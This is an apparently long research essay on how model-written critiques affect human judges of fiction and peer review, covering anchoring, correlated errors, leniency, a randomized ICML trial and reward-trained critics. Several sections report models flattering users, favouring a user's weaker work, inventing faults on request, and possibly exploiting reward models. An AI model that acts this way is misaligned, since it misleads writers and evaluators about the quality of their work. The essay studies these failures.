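*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on subjective tasks, which are closer to literary judgment. In it, 410 crowd workers provided more than 7,000 annotations. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the overall distribution of their labels moved toward the model's. They did not work any faster, but they felt more confident. When graded, the model scored much higher against the assisted labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

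Greater agreement with a model may be justified, because the model's suggestion might be right, but a subjective task often has no correct answer to check it against. The rise in confidence is also a bad sign, because a juror who has absorbed the model's opinion may defend it more firmly than she would her own.

People do not always accept suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received good suggestions produced more accurate and consistent labels. They accepted roughly 70 percent of the suggestions, a rate that did not rise as they got used to the system, and they corrected many of its errors. But the task had expert labels to measure against and high-quality suggestions. A juror has less evidence for deciding whether to reject a critique.

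All three experiments used fixed labels, so they do not show how strongly a page of comments without a score would anchor a judge. Comments can still imply a score, and a juror who reads that a story reaches the level of Alice Munro will probably start from a high one.

### Reasons the judge can borrow

A critique also gives reasons, which can persuade a judge more than a verdict alone does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking whether statements were factually correct. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted people, while those who saw only evidence, search results or a debate did not. However, debates and search results didn't help when the model was right either, possibly because people ignored them. Evidence without a verdict may therefore be the safest kind of help, at least for questions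 of fact.

A pair of quotations from the story is the closest that feedback on fiction comes to evidence without a verdict. If one quotation has a father dying in March on page one and the other has him dying in May on page nine, a juror can check the contradiction herself. A comment such as "The ending feels unearned because the emotional groundwork is thin" gives her a verdict and a reason but little to check.

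Judges often have to justify their decisions, so ready-made reasons are tempting. In the experiment at OpenAI, labelers edited only 15.3 percent of the model's critiques they adopted. A juror who borrows a reason from a model may present it to the other jurors as her own, and they will treat it as an independent opinion.

### When several judges read the same critique

Prizes and conferences use several judges partly because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. This works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* judges gives a score that differs from the work's true merit by a random error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is

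σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If three judges' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average score is 0.33σ². If reading the same critique raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance rises to 0.73σ², and the three judges are about as reliable as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.6σ². Two independent judges, with a variance of 0.5σ², would be more reliable than a hundred who shared the critique.

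This calculation assumes that the critique leaves each judge's own accuracy unchanged. A good critique would improve it. Suppose the critique implies a score that is as accurate as one judge's and has an unrelated error, and each judge mixes that score with her own. If the critique gets a weight of *w*, the variance of the average for three judges is

σ²((1 − *w*)² ÷ 3 + *w*²)

At a weight of 0.25, the variance falls to 0.25σ², the same as if a fourth judge had joined the panel. At 0.5 it is back to 0.33σ², and above that the panel would do better without the critique. A shared critique can therefore help a panel if the judges treat it as one more opinion, but harm it if they defer to the critique. A biased critique, for example one that favors conventional endings, also shifts every judge's score by *w* times the bias, and averaging does not reduce this shift.

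Judges who make the same errors agree with each other, so their agreement can be mistaken for reliability. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.86 to 0.94 among three model judges on nearly every quality, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 among experts and 0.43 to 0.71 among non-experts. But the model judges preferred the AI stories while the experts preferred the human ones, so by the experts' standard the model judges shared an error.

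#### Peer reviews that raise the same problems

Gusev cites a 1990 study in which two peer reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common. He then tested whether this is changing, using 299,168 reviews from ICLR and about 210,000 from other conferences and journals.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems raised in each review and then matched those shared by different reviews of the same paper. Gusev defines the overlap between two reviews as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20 percent.

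Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. The number of problems per review hardly changed, but the number of different problems in three reviews of a paper fell from 19.9 to 19.0. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. The overlap nearly doubled, but authors missed out on less than one problem per paper.

Gusev also used a detector to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. To test whether similar wording could make problems easier to match, he had GPT-6 Luna rewrite older human reviews while keeping their content. This raised the overlap by less than one point, so style can explain only part of the gap.

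The study does not show that language models caused the rise. Reviewers who use them may have less time or expertise than other reviewers, for example, and might raise the most obvious problems anyway. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, possibly because language models helped with some of them without leaving a trace in the text, or for reasons unrelated to the models. The measurements also depend on language models, and people checked only the first step, in which GPT-6 Luna listed the problems. According to Gusev, models also wrote all of the paper's code and text under human supervision.

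More overlap would be good if reviewers were converging on each paper's most serious problem, but Gusev did not measure whether the shared problems were serious or even real. Overlap is also not the same as the correlation ρ in the formula, which concerns errors in scores. Still, we would expect the number of different problems to fall if more reviewers were starting from similar critiques.

### Higher scores and a narrower range

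Agreement about a paper's problems may not affect its scores, so researchers have also compared scores from reviews written with and without a model. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated from each review's vocabulary how much of it a model had written, and counted the review as assisted if the estimate was above 15 percent. Among papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 with both kinds of review, assisted reviews gave scores about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than unassisted reviews of the same paper.

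The average doesn't show how much the effect depended on a paper's quality. Assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and the gap disappeared as paper quality rose. If a jury's scores followed the same pattern, poor manuscripts would gain the most.

The researchers also had GPT-4o review some of the papers by itself. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. Its scores for human-written ICLR 2025 papers were about 1.6 points higher than those of the human reviewers. Reviewers who use models evidently correct much but not all of this leniency. The comparison doesn't show how they do this. They might lower the model's score, ask it for harsher comments or use it only to expand their own comments.

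In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-5-mini score papers more accurately by telling it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths and giving it a reference paper for every possible score. It still overrated the papers that human reviewers had scored low.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three newer models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, the most selective category. The table gives the median score for each group.

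| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Only Gemini was generally more lenient than the human reviewers, so current models do not necessarily inflate scores. But all three models compressed their scores. None gave the lowest or highest possible score, and none significantly distinguished the talks from the posters. The comparison favours the human reviewers somewhat, because the conference based its decisions partly on their scores and because averaging several scores allows finer distinctions. Still, a prize jury mostly has to choose among good manuscripts, and these models were least useful for that kind of choice.

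Model reviewers may also reward the wrong qualities. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model reviewed 100 human papers and model-written papers on the same topics. The model-written paper scored higher in 66 percent of the pairs and the human one in 26 percent, even though the system that wrote the model's papers had predicted its results without running experiments. Human annotators did not share this preference. The model reviewers also gave persistently low scores to some papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness. Yet when a model revised weak papers by following the model reviews, human evaluators agreed that the papers had improved.

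### The randomized trial at ICML 2026

Most of the evidence on scores from model-assisted reviewers is observational, so reviewers who choose to use a model may already be more lenient. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomized trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received more than 24,000 papers. The trial compared two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

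The policies on model use had almost no effect on verdicts. On the 940 papers that had reviews from both randomized groups, reviewers who could use a model scored the paper 0.002 points higher on a six-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a separate comparison, the acceptance rate was 27.0 percent for papers randomly switched to the ban and 26.5 percent for papers that stayed under the other policy. Reviewers who could use a model wrote reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

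This is the best evidence that limited help need not change verdicts, but the trial compared policies, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban reported using a model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use it forbade. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classified only 48.2 percent of those written under the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35.4 percent of those written under the permissive policy.

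How much the trial can rule out depends on how far permission raised model use. The leniency that Sharma, Joachims and Dean found at ICLR would be about 0.14 points on ICML's shorter scale. If permission raised model use by 13 percentage points, as the detector suggests, that leniency would raise the average score by only 0.02 points, too little for the trial to detect. The survey suggests a much larger rise in model use, since 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model. The same leniency would then raise the average score by about 0.09 points, just outside the trial's interval. The survey covered volunteers, most of whom had not been randomly assigned to a policy, so neither figure is certain.

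The trial also tested a mild form of assistance. Even ICML's permissive policy prohibited reviewers from asking a model what was wrong with a paper. A prize that gave every juror a model's critique of each novel would provide that kind of help.

Permission slightly raised the ratings that senior reviewers gave to the reviews themselves, but only in the comparison between papers, not when the randomized groups reviewed the same paper. About half of that rise disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the reviews. They cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Length could similarly mislead a prize organizer who checks the quality of jurors' reports.

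### Critique-assisted evaluation of fiction

A brief search found no experiment in which people judged stories with and without a model's critique. The nearest method is COEVAL, which the survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) describes. A model evaluates the text first, and people then check the results and revise about 20 percent of the scores. People might have given the other 80 percent of the scores on their own, or seeing the model's scores might have anchored them. Only a comparison with people who had not seen the model's scores could show which.

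An experiment of this kind would need to account for the effect of thinking about a story for longer. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, collected immediate and reflective judgments of AI-generated stories from 115 readers. Reflection substantially changed the ratings and how much readers agreed with each other, even though they saw no critique from a model. If jurors changed their scores after reading a critique, some might have done so after simply thinking for longer.

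Researchers could give some jurors a critique, ask others to spend the same time making notes, and have a third group score the story immediately. If they deliberately damaged the plots, each story would have at least one fault that every juror ought to find. Some critiques should identify this fault and others mention only clumsy sentences. The results from peer review suggest that critiques of the sentences alone would lead jurors to score damaged stories too high, but nobody appears to have tested this.

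### How assisted verdicts could shape the next model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes showing model-generated critiques to human raters to help them evaluate work that is hard to judge alone. It also warns that raters may always defer to a model that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation. If a developer then used the raters' verdicts as preference data, the next model would learn from judgments that an earlier model had influenced.

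The existence of such a loop for creative writing is an inference, because none of the studies above followed model-assisted judgments through training to a new model and its critiques. The studies do support the first step, in which suggestions move people's judgments toward the model's. The next step would follow from the way preference training magnifies small advantages.

Suppose raters are evenly divided over whether the butcher's story should end with the sisters' reconciliation or with Ruth's question about the price. They then read a critique that recommends the reconciliation, and one rater in five follows it while the others remain evenly split. The reconciliation now wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so its reward is about 0.41 higher. With a tilt strength of 2, training raises the share of reconciliations in the model's own stories from 50 to 69 percent. If the developer repeats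 the process on the trained model with the same kind of critique, the share rises to 84 percent, although raters would still be evenly divided without the critiques.

A developer might not notice this, because assisted labels can make a model look more accurate than labels from people working alone do, as the crowd-work experiment showed. If the developer also tested the new model with assisted raters, those raters could approve of it more because it now wrote what the critiques recommended.

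The loop could also be beneficial. In the experiment at OpenAI, critiques helped labelers find real flaws and give lower scores, and training on such judgments might produce a model that makes fewer of those flaws. Repeated training would strengthen both what the critiques get right and what they get wrong. The outcome for fiction would depend on whether the critiques identified the real problem more often than unassisted raters did, and on whether the model that wrote them favored a particular kind of writing.

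Evidence is especially scarce on how critiques affect raters who compare answers, even though preference training depends on comparisons. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task, but switched to listing faults because comparisons were harder to work with. A developer could look for the loop by withholding critiques from a random group of raters and checking whether their choices differed from the other raters' choices.

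## Attempts to produce better feedback

Developers can train a model to produce better critiques, but writers and judges can only change what they show it, what they ask for and when they read the answer.

### Training a model on ratings of feedback

Stahl and colleagues trained three small models (versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters) to give better feedback on stories. They had no ideal critiques for the models to imitate, so they rewarded feedback using the scoring models they had trained on Rashkin and colleagues' human ratings. These models scored priority, specificity and actionability separately from 0 to 1, and the reward was the average of the three scores.

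For every story, the model in training writes eight critiques. Their rewards matter only in comparison with one another. The *advantage* of critique *i*, which determines how training treats it, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Suppose eight critiques of the butcher's story receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two critiques more likely and the last three less likely.

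Because the comparison is relative, the best of eight poor critiques still gets a positive advantage, even if all eight miss the buyer's letter. Averaging the three scores also lets a critique make up for missing the main problem with high scores elsewhere. A critique that names the letter but suggests no remedy might score 0.8 for priority, 0.9 for specificity and 0.4 for actionability. One that ignores the letter but offers new lines for the quarrel might score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives the same average of 0.7.

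The researchers trained on 908 stories from each of three collections: Rashkin and colleagues' very short stories, moral tales averaging 302 words, and Reddit stories averaging 735 words. They capped the prompt, including the story, at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is about 1/120 the length of a 90,000-word novel.

#### What the evaluators thought

Rewards rose sharply, with Gemma's average priority score across the three collections going from 0.67 to 0.87. But these scores come from the reward models used in training, so Gemma could have learned either to give better feedback or to exploit the reward models' mistakes. With the prompt that named no kinds of fault, Llama's average reward rose on all three collections, yet on each one a panel of larger models ranked the trained version's critiques below the untrained version's.

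In a more independent test, five native English speakers with writing or editing experience rated 600 critiques from four systems on five-point scales.

| System | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
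| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The version trained on actionability alone did best on every measure. It beat untrained Gemma (Gemma without the new training) by 0.46 in constructiveness, which is a success for a method that needs few resources. Training on all three criteria gained only 0.14 and left the human ratings for priority almost unchanged, although the reward model's scores for priority had improved substantially. The priority reward model is the least reliable of the three. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with the evaluators' ratings, compared with 0.42 for actionability and 0.53 for specificity.

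Gemma already led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.36 before training, and Google has since released several newer Flash models, so the comparison with Gemini is less impressive than it looks. On undamaged stories, training improved Gemma's average rank among 14 systems only from 2.90 to 2.86, according to the model judges, though Stahl and colleagues report that their method works especially well on those stories.

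The evaluators often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31). An average over many ratings can still be informative, and both trained versions were rated significantly more constructive than untrained Gemma. But an individual writer might prefer a critique that the evaluators disliked.

### Whether judges reward criticism or instructions

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Stahl and colleagues trained versions of Gemma without some of them. Three larger models saw each pair of critiques in both orders and chose the more constructive one by majority vote. The table gives each version's priority score, averaged over the three collections, and its average rank among the eight versions, where a lower rank is better.

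| Trained on | Priority score | Rank: very short stories | Rank: moral tales | Rank: Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.67 | 4.53 | 5.86 | 5.00 |
| Priority | 0.94 | 5.94 | 5.47 | 6.48 |
| Specificity | 0.71 | 4.18 | 4.01 | 4.26 |
| Actionability | 0.83 | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.10 |
| Specificity and actionability | 0.79 | 4.33 | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| Priority and actionability | 0.90 | 4.22 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
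| Priority and specificity | 0.88 | 5.71 | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| All three | 0.87 | 4.03 | 5.44 | 4.13 |

The version trained on priority alone scored highest on priority, but the judges ranked it last on two of the three collections, below the untrained model. The version trained on actionability alone came first on all three.

Stahl and colleagues conclude that the judges find a critique less constructive if it names a critical problem without suggesting a fix. This is reasonable, since a writer may need help fixing the problem. But the judges may also have favoured critiques that looked like a list of instructions, whether or not the instructions were good. Or the version trained on priority may have learned to score higher with the priority reward model without getting better at finding the main problem. The human evaluators did not rate this version, so the study cannot distinguish between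 these explanations.

The human ratings do not settle the question either, because the rating guidelines favour specific instructions. A critique gets full marks for actionability if it gives clear instructions or an example of how to rewrite a section, but only three out of five if it identifies a weakness and leaves the author to work out the remedy. The top mark for constructiveness also requires a clear path forward, so the two ratings would tend to rise together even if following the instructions did not improve the story. The ratings used to train the actionability reward model did record whether following the advice would make the story better, but no one revised a story to check this for either set of ratings.

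The question "What does the reader gain by learning of the sale before Ruth does?" would therefore score poorly for actionability, though it addresses the most important decision in the butcher's story. The suggestion "Change 'Joan looked away' to 'Joan studied the drain in the floor'" would get full marks. Yet in Maier and colleagues' experiment, questions led people to develop their own ideas far more than suggestions did.

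The paper's example of a rating form shows how actionable advice can be wrong. It includes four critiques of a three-sentence story about Bob, who wants to run a marathon but never trains for it. Two describe "The marathon came and went without Bob" as passive and propose "Bob missed the marathon." The original sentence is active, and the replacement is duller. All four also raise the question of what kept Bob from training, though the vagueness may be the joke, since it makes his reasons sound like excuses.

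None of the three reward models measures accuracy, a limitation Stahl and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the reward models reflect the consensus of particular annotators, so training could impose one culture's idea of good writing and suppress dialect, unusual style and unfamiliar ways of telling a story. Another risk is that writers accept ready-made solutions instead of learning to find their own. The study did not measure whether training made the critiques more alike, or whether following them would make stories more alike.

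### Rewarding the revision

A developer could reward a critique according to the revision it produces. Advice that sounds useful but makes the text worse would then earn a low reward. Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, tested this on persuasive letters about automation and the minimum wage by economics students at the University of Michigan. For each letter they had the first draft, comments from three classmates and the student's revision. Their method has five steps:

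1. Train a model to revise drafts as the students did, so that it can stand in for a student.
2. Train a second model, the critic, to imitate the classmates' comments.
3. Have the critic comment on a draft several times, and have the simulated student revise the draft once for each set of comments.
4. Have GPT-4 grade the revised letters by the course's marking scheme.
5. Train the critic to prefer the comments that led to the best revision over those that led to the worst, then repeat from step 3.

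The researchers tested the critics with a different simulated student, based on GPT-3.5. Revised letters averaged 77.0 out of 100 after comments from GPT-4, 79.4 after comments from the critic that had only imitated classmates, and 80.0 after comments from the best of the further-trained critics. Most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from imitating classmates, and further training with the reward for revisions added at most 0.6 points. A third round of training brought no improvement over imitation alone. No real students revised their work with these comments.

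The simulated students were also poor substitutes for real ones. In ten letters that a person checked, real students averaged 4.5 changes that followed the comments and 1.4 that did not. The simulator used for training made more unrequested than requested changes at two of its three settings. Nair and colleagues advise against using such simulations in place of real students.

Training on revisions reduced the amount of praise, probably because praise gives the simulated student nothing to change. The method could therefore help remedy flattery, but it could also discourage praise that tells a writer what to keep. A larger share of the critic's comments also addressed particular words, sentences or paragraphs, especially when the simulated student made few edits. Nair and colleagues welcomed this because the critic had made few such comments before. In fiction it could be harmful, because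 if a simulated author can polish a sentence but cannot reorganize a plot, the critic will learn to recommend polishing.

Stahl and colleagues describe a related method for college English writing, by Wang and Liu (2025), that balances specificity and actionability against the results of revision. *CEAES* (Li and Pan, 2025) instead trains a model to keep its feedback consistent with the essay's score. That could discourage glowing comments on a weak essay, but it does not test whether the comments help.

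Rewarding critiques for the revisions they lead to works best where someone can check the result. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to critiques of computer code, which test cases can check. *RealCritic* (2025) evaluates critiques on reasoning problems because these usually have a single definitive answer. Even when there is no definitive answer, a revision can expose bad advice. In an example from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a critic told a model to cite academic studies, and the model made things up. A reward based only on how thorough the critique sounded would not have penalized that advice.

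#### The cost for a novel

If a critic commented eight times on a 90,000-word novel, the simulated author would have to write eight revised novels, or 720,000 words, to produce one pair of preferred and rejected critiques. Nair and colleagues trained on 291 letters. With 291 novels, a single round would require about 210 million words of revision.

A language model could write that much, but judging it would be harder. At six hours per novel, reading every revision once would take one person about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. A model judge would be faster, but the critic would then learn to recommend whatever the judge scored highly. If the judge overrated elaborate prose, as the one in Tutone and colleagues' study seemed to, the critic would learn to recommend it.

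The developer would also need records of how novelists respond to editors, but most drafts and editorial letters are presumably private. Real novelists could revise their own books, but each revision would take months, and a novelist could hardly return to the same draft to try eight different sets of comments.

Revising only the affected scenes would take much less work. In the butcher's story, the simulated author could move the letter by rewriting two scenes. But a judge would still have to read the whole story to tell whether the ending had become more surprising.

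### What writers and judges can do

#### Leaving out the author

Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often gave more positive comments when users claimed to have written a text or to like it, so the simplest precaution is to submit the text without mentioning either. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a simple statement of the user's opinion was the main cause of sycophancy, while the user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect. This suggests that a novelist gains more by withholding her opinion of the book than by claiming to be a professional editor.

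Hiding authorship removes only the flattery that depends on it, not the praise a model gives to everyone's work. Many assistants also now save notes about a user between conversations, and these may reveal who wrote the text. A writer can reduce this risk by turning memory off or using a temporary chat.

#### Comparing two drafts

Asking which of two drafts is better forces a choice even from a model that calls every draft excellent, but the model can favour the writer's draft if it knows which one is hers. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models pairs of poems and attributed the weaker poem in each pair to the user. Even with no saved notes about the user, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the weaker poem in 52.5 percent of pairs.

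A writer should therefore label the drafts A and B, without indicating which is newer, and ask again with the order reversed. An answer that changes with the order is worth little. Stahl and colleagues used a similar procedure with their model judges, but they did not test whether it gives authors more honest feedback on successive drafts. A comparison also cannot show whether either draft is good, and the model may choose the more elaborate one.

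#### Describing a reader

For *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation*, Benharrak, Zindulka and colleagues (2023) built a text editor in which writers described one or more target readers and GPT-3.5 commented as each of them. Sixteen people tried it in two studies, mostly on academic and professional texts. They liked getting several perspectives, and one suggested using a persona to check whether a story suited a publisher of books for children aged 10 to 14.

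The personas did little to reduce praise. Of 68 comments collected in the second study, 63 emphasized what was good about the text, and 47 suggested adding examples. When one participant created a "mean" persona, it stayed polite and warned that its mean attitude might make its feedback less credible. GPT-3.5 may have copied some of this tone from the sample comments in the researchers' prompt, one of which began with what a history professor valued in the text. Current models may be better at playing a stern reader.

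The study had no comparison group and did not check the personas' reactions against those of real readers, so it does not show that personas improve a text. Personas could still help in fiction by showing the model what the writer is attempting. For example, a persona who enjoys dread more than surprise would have a reason to leave the buyer's letter where it is.

A writer could give the model criteria to apply, rather than a description of a reader. *Writer-R1* (2026) had six models revise their drafts using either general feedback or feedback based on criteria generated for the task. It reports that the criteria improved the drafts' scores. Because models did the revising, the result may not carry over to human authors.

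#### Requiring quotations

If every criticism must quote the text, the writer can check whether the passage exists and has the alleged fault. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting poor model-written peer reviews, uses similar checks. It flags criticism without evidence and compares claims, such as claims that something is missing, with the full paper.

The quotations are worth checking, because models in Ahuja and colleagues' tests on plot holes sometimes gave the right verdict but quoted the wrong lines. A quotation also does not make a criticism valid, as the two comments on Bob's marathon show, and it helps little when the problem is something missing, such as a scene the story needs.

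A second request to a model can test each criticism. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), a model judge receives a reported problem with its location and an explanation, and decides whether it is real or a false alarm. The prompt attributes the report to a colleague, so the judge is not defending its own criticism. It also includes a request for care to avoid getting the paper's authors into trouble, which might make the judge too ready to dismiss real problems. A writer could run a similar check in a new conversation with more neutral wording.

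#### Recording a verdict first

A juror can write down a score and the main reasons for it before reading a critique. The juror can then see any later change and ask whether the critique pointed to something in the story or was merely persuasive.

The evidence for this precaution is indirect. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiment, comments that arrived after reviewers had chosen a score left average scores about the same, but those comments did not assess the papers. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers influenced people's feelings and judgments even when they recognized it as insincere, so resolving to ignore a critique's flattery may not be enough. However, a juror who has already committed to a verdict may resist a valid criticism.

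### How harshness creates false faults

Writers who are tired of praise often ask a model to be brutal. A model can obey such a request by inventing faults.

Liang and colleagues ran experiments with five recent Claude models. In one conversation, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by uncritical feedback and complained of getting reassurance instead of correction. The model could save a note about this. In a new conversation, with the note loaded, it evaluated 40 sound arguments. Without notes, no model alleged flaws in more than 4 percent of the arguments. With notes, four of the five models did so in 46 to 65 percent, including Claude Opus 4.7, which rose from about 1 percent to 60 percent.

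The notes also made models harsher or kinder toward users' poems, regardless of the poems' quality. When the user's poem was the stronger of two, Opus 4.7 preferred it 55 percent of the time without notes and 24 percent of the time with them. When the user's poem was the weaker one, notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for it from 21 to 55 percent.

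The models in this experiment received the requests through memory, so the results show that one request can affect how a model responds to later ones. The experiment did not test how much "be brutal" would distort a critique in the same conversation. Of the notes about uncritical feedback, 92 percent contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. If a novelist once asked for harsh comments on a synopsis, a model might invent faults in a finished chapter months later.

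Harsher feedback can contain more false criticisms than correct ones. Suppose that 20 of a manuscript's 100 scenes have a serious fault, and that a model detects 16 of these faults and wrongly criticizes 1 percent of the sound scenes. Nearly all its criticisms are then correct. If making the model harsher led it to detect all 20 faults but also to criticize 60 percent of the sound scenes, 48 of its 68 criticisms would be false, and the author would have to work out which 20 were correct.

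Demanding a fixed number of faults creates the same problem. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a prompt that requires a model to find exactly three flaws in its own draft, to prevent empty critiques. If the prompt were applied to a story with one serious flaw, the model would have to list two more, which might be trivial or imaginary.

Asking a model for accurate feedback is probably safer than asking for harsh feedback. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instruction reduced flattery but did not eliminate it. A request for critique should also allow the model to report that nothing serious is wrong. Models sometimes call damaged stories perfect, so the writer also needs a way to check the feedback.

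A writer can test a model's feedback by borrowing Rashkin and colleagues' method. She can give the model a published story she admires, preferably an obscure one the model is unlikely to recognize, and then a copy with an essential scene removed. If the model finds serious faults in the original, it is probably too harsh. If it praises the damaged copy as warmly as the original, its praise of her own manuscript means little.
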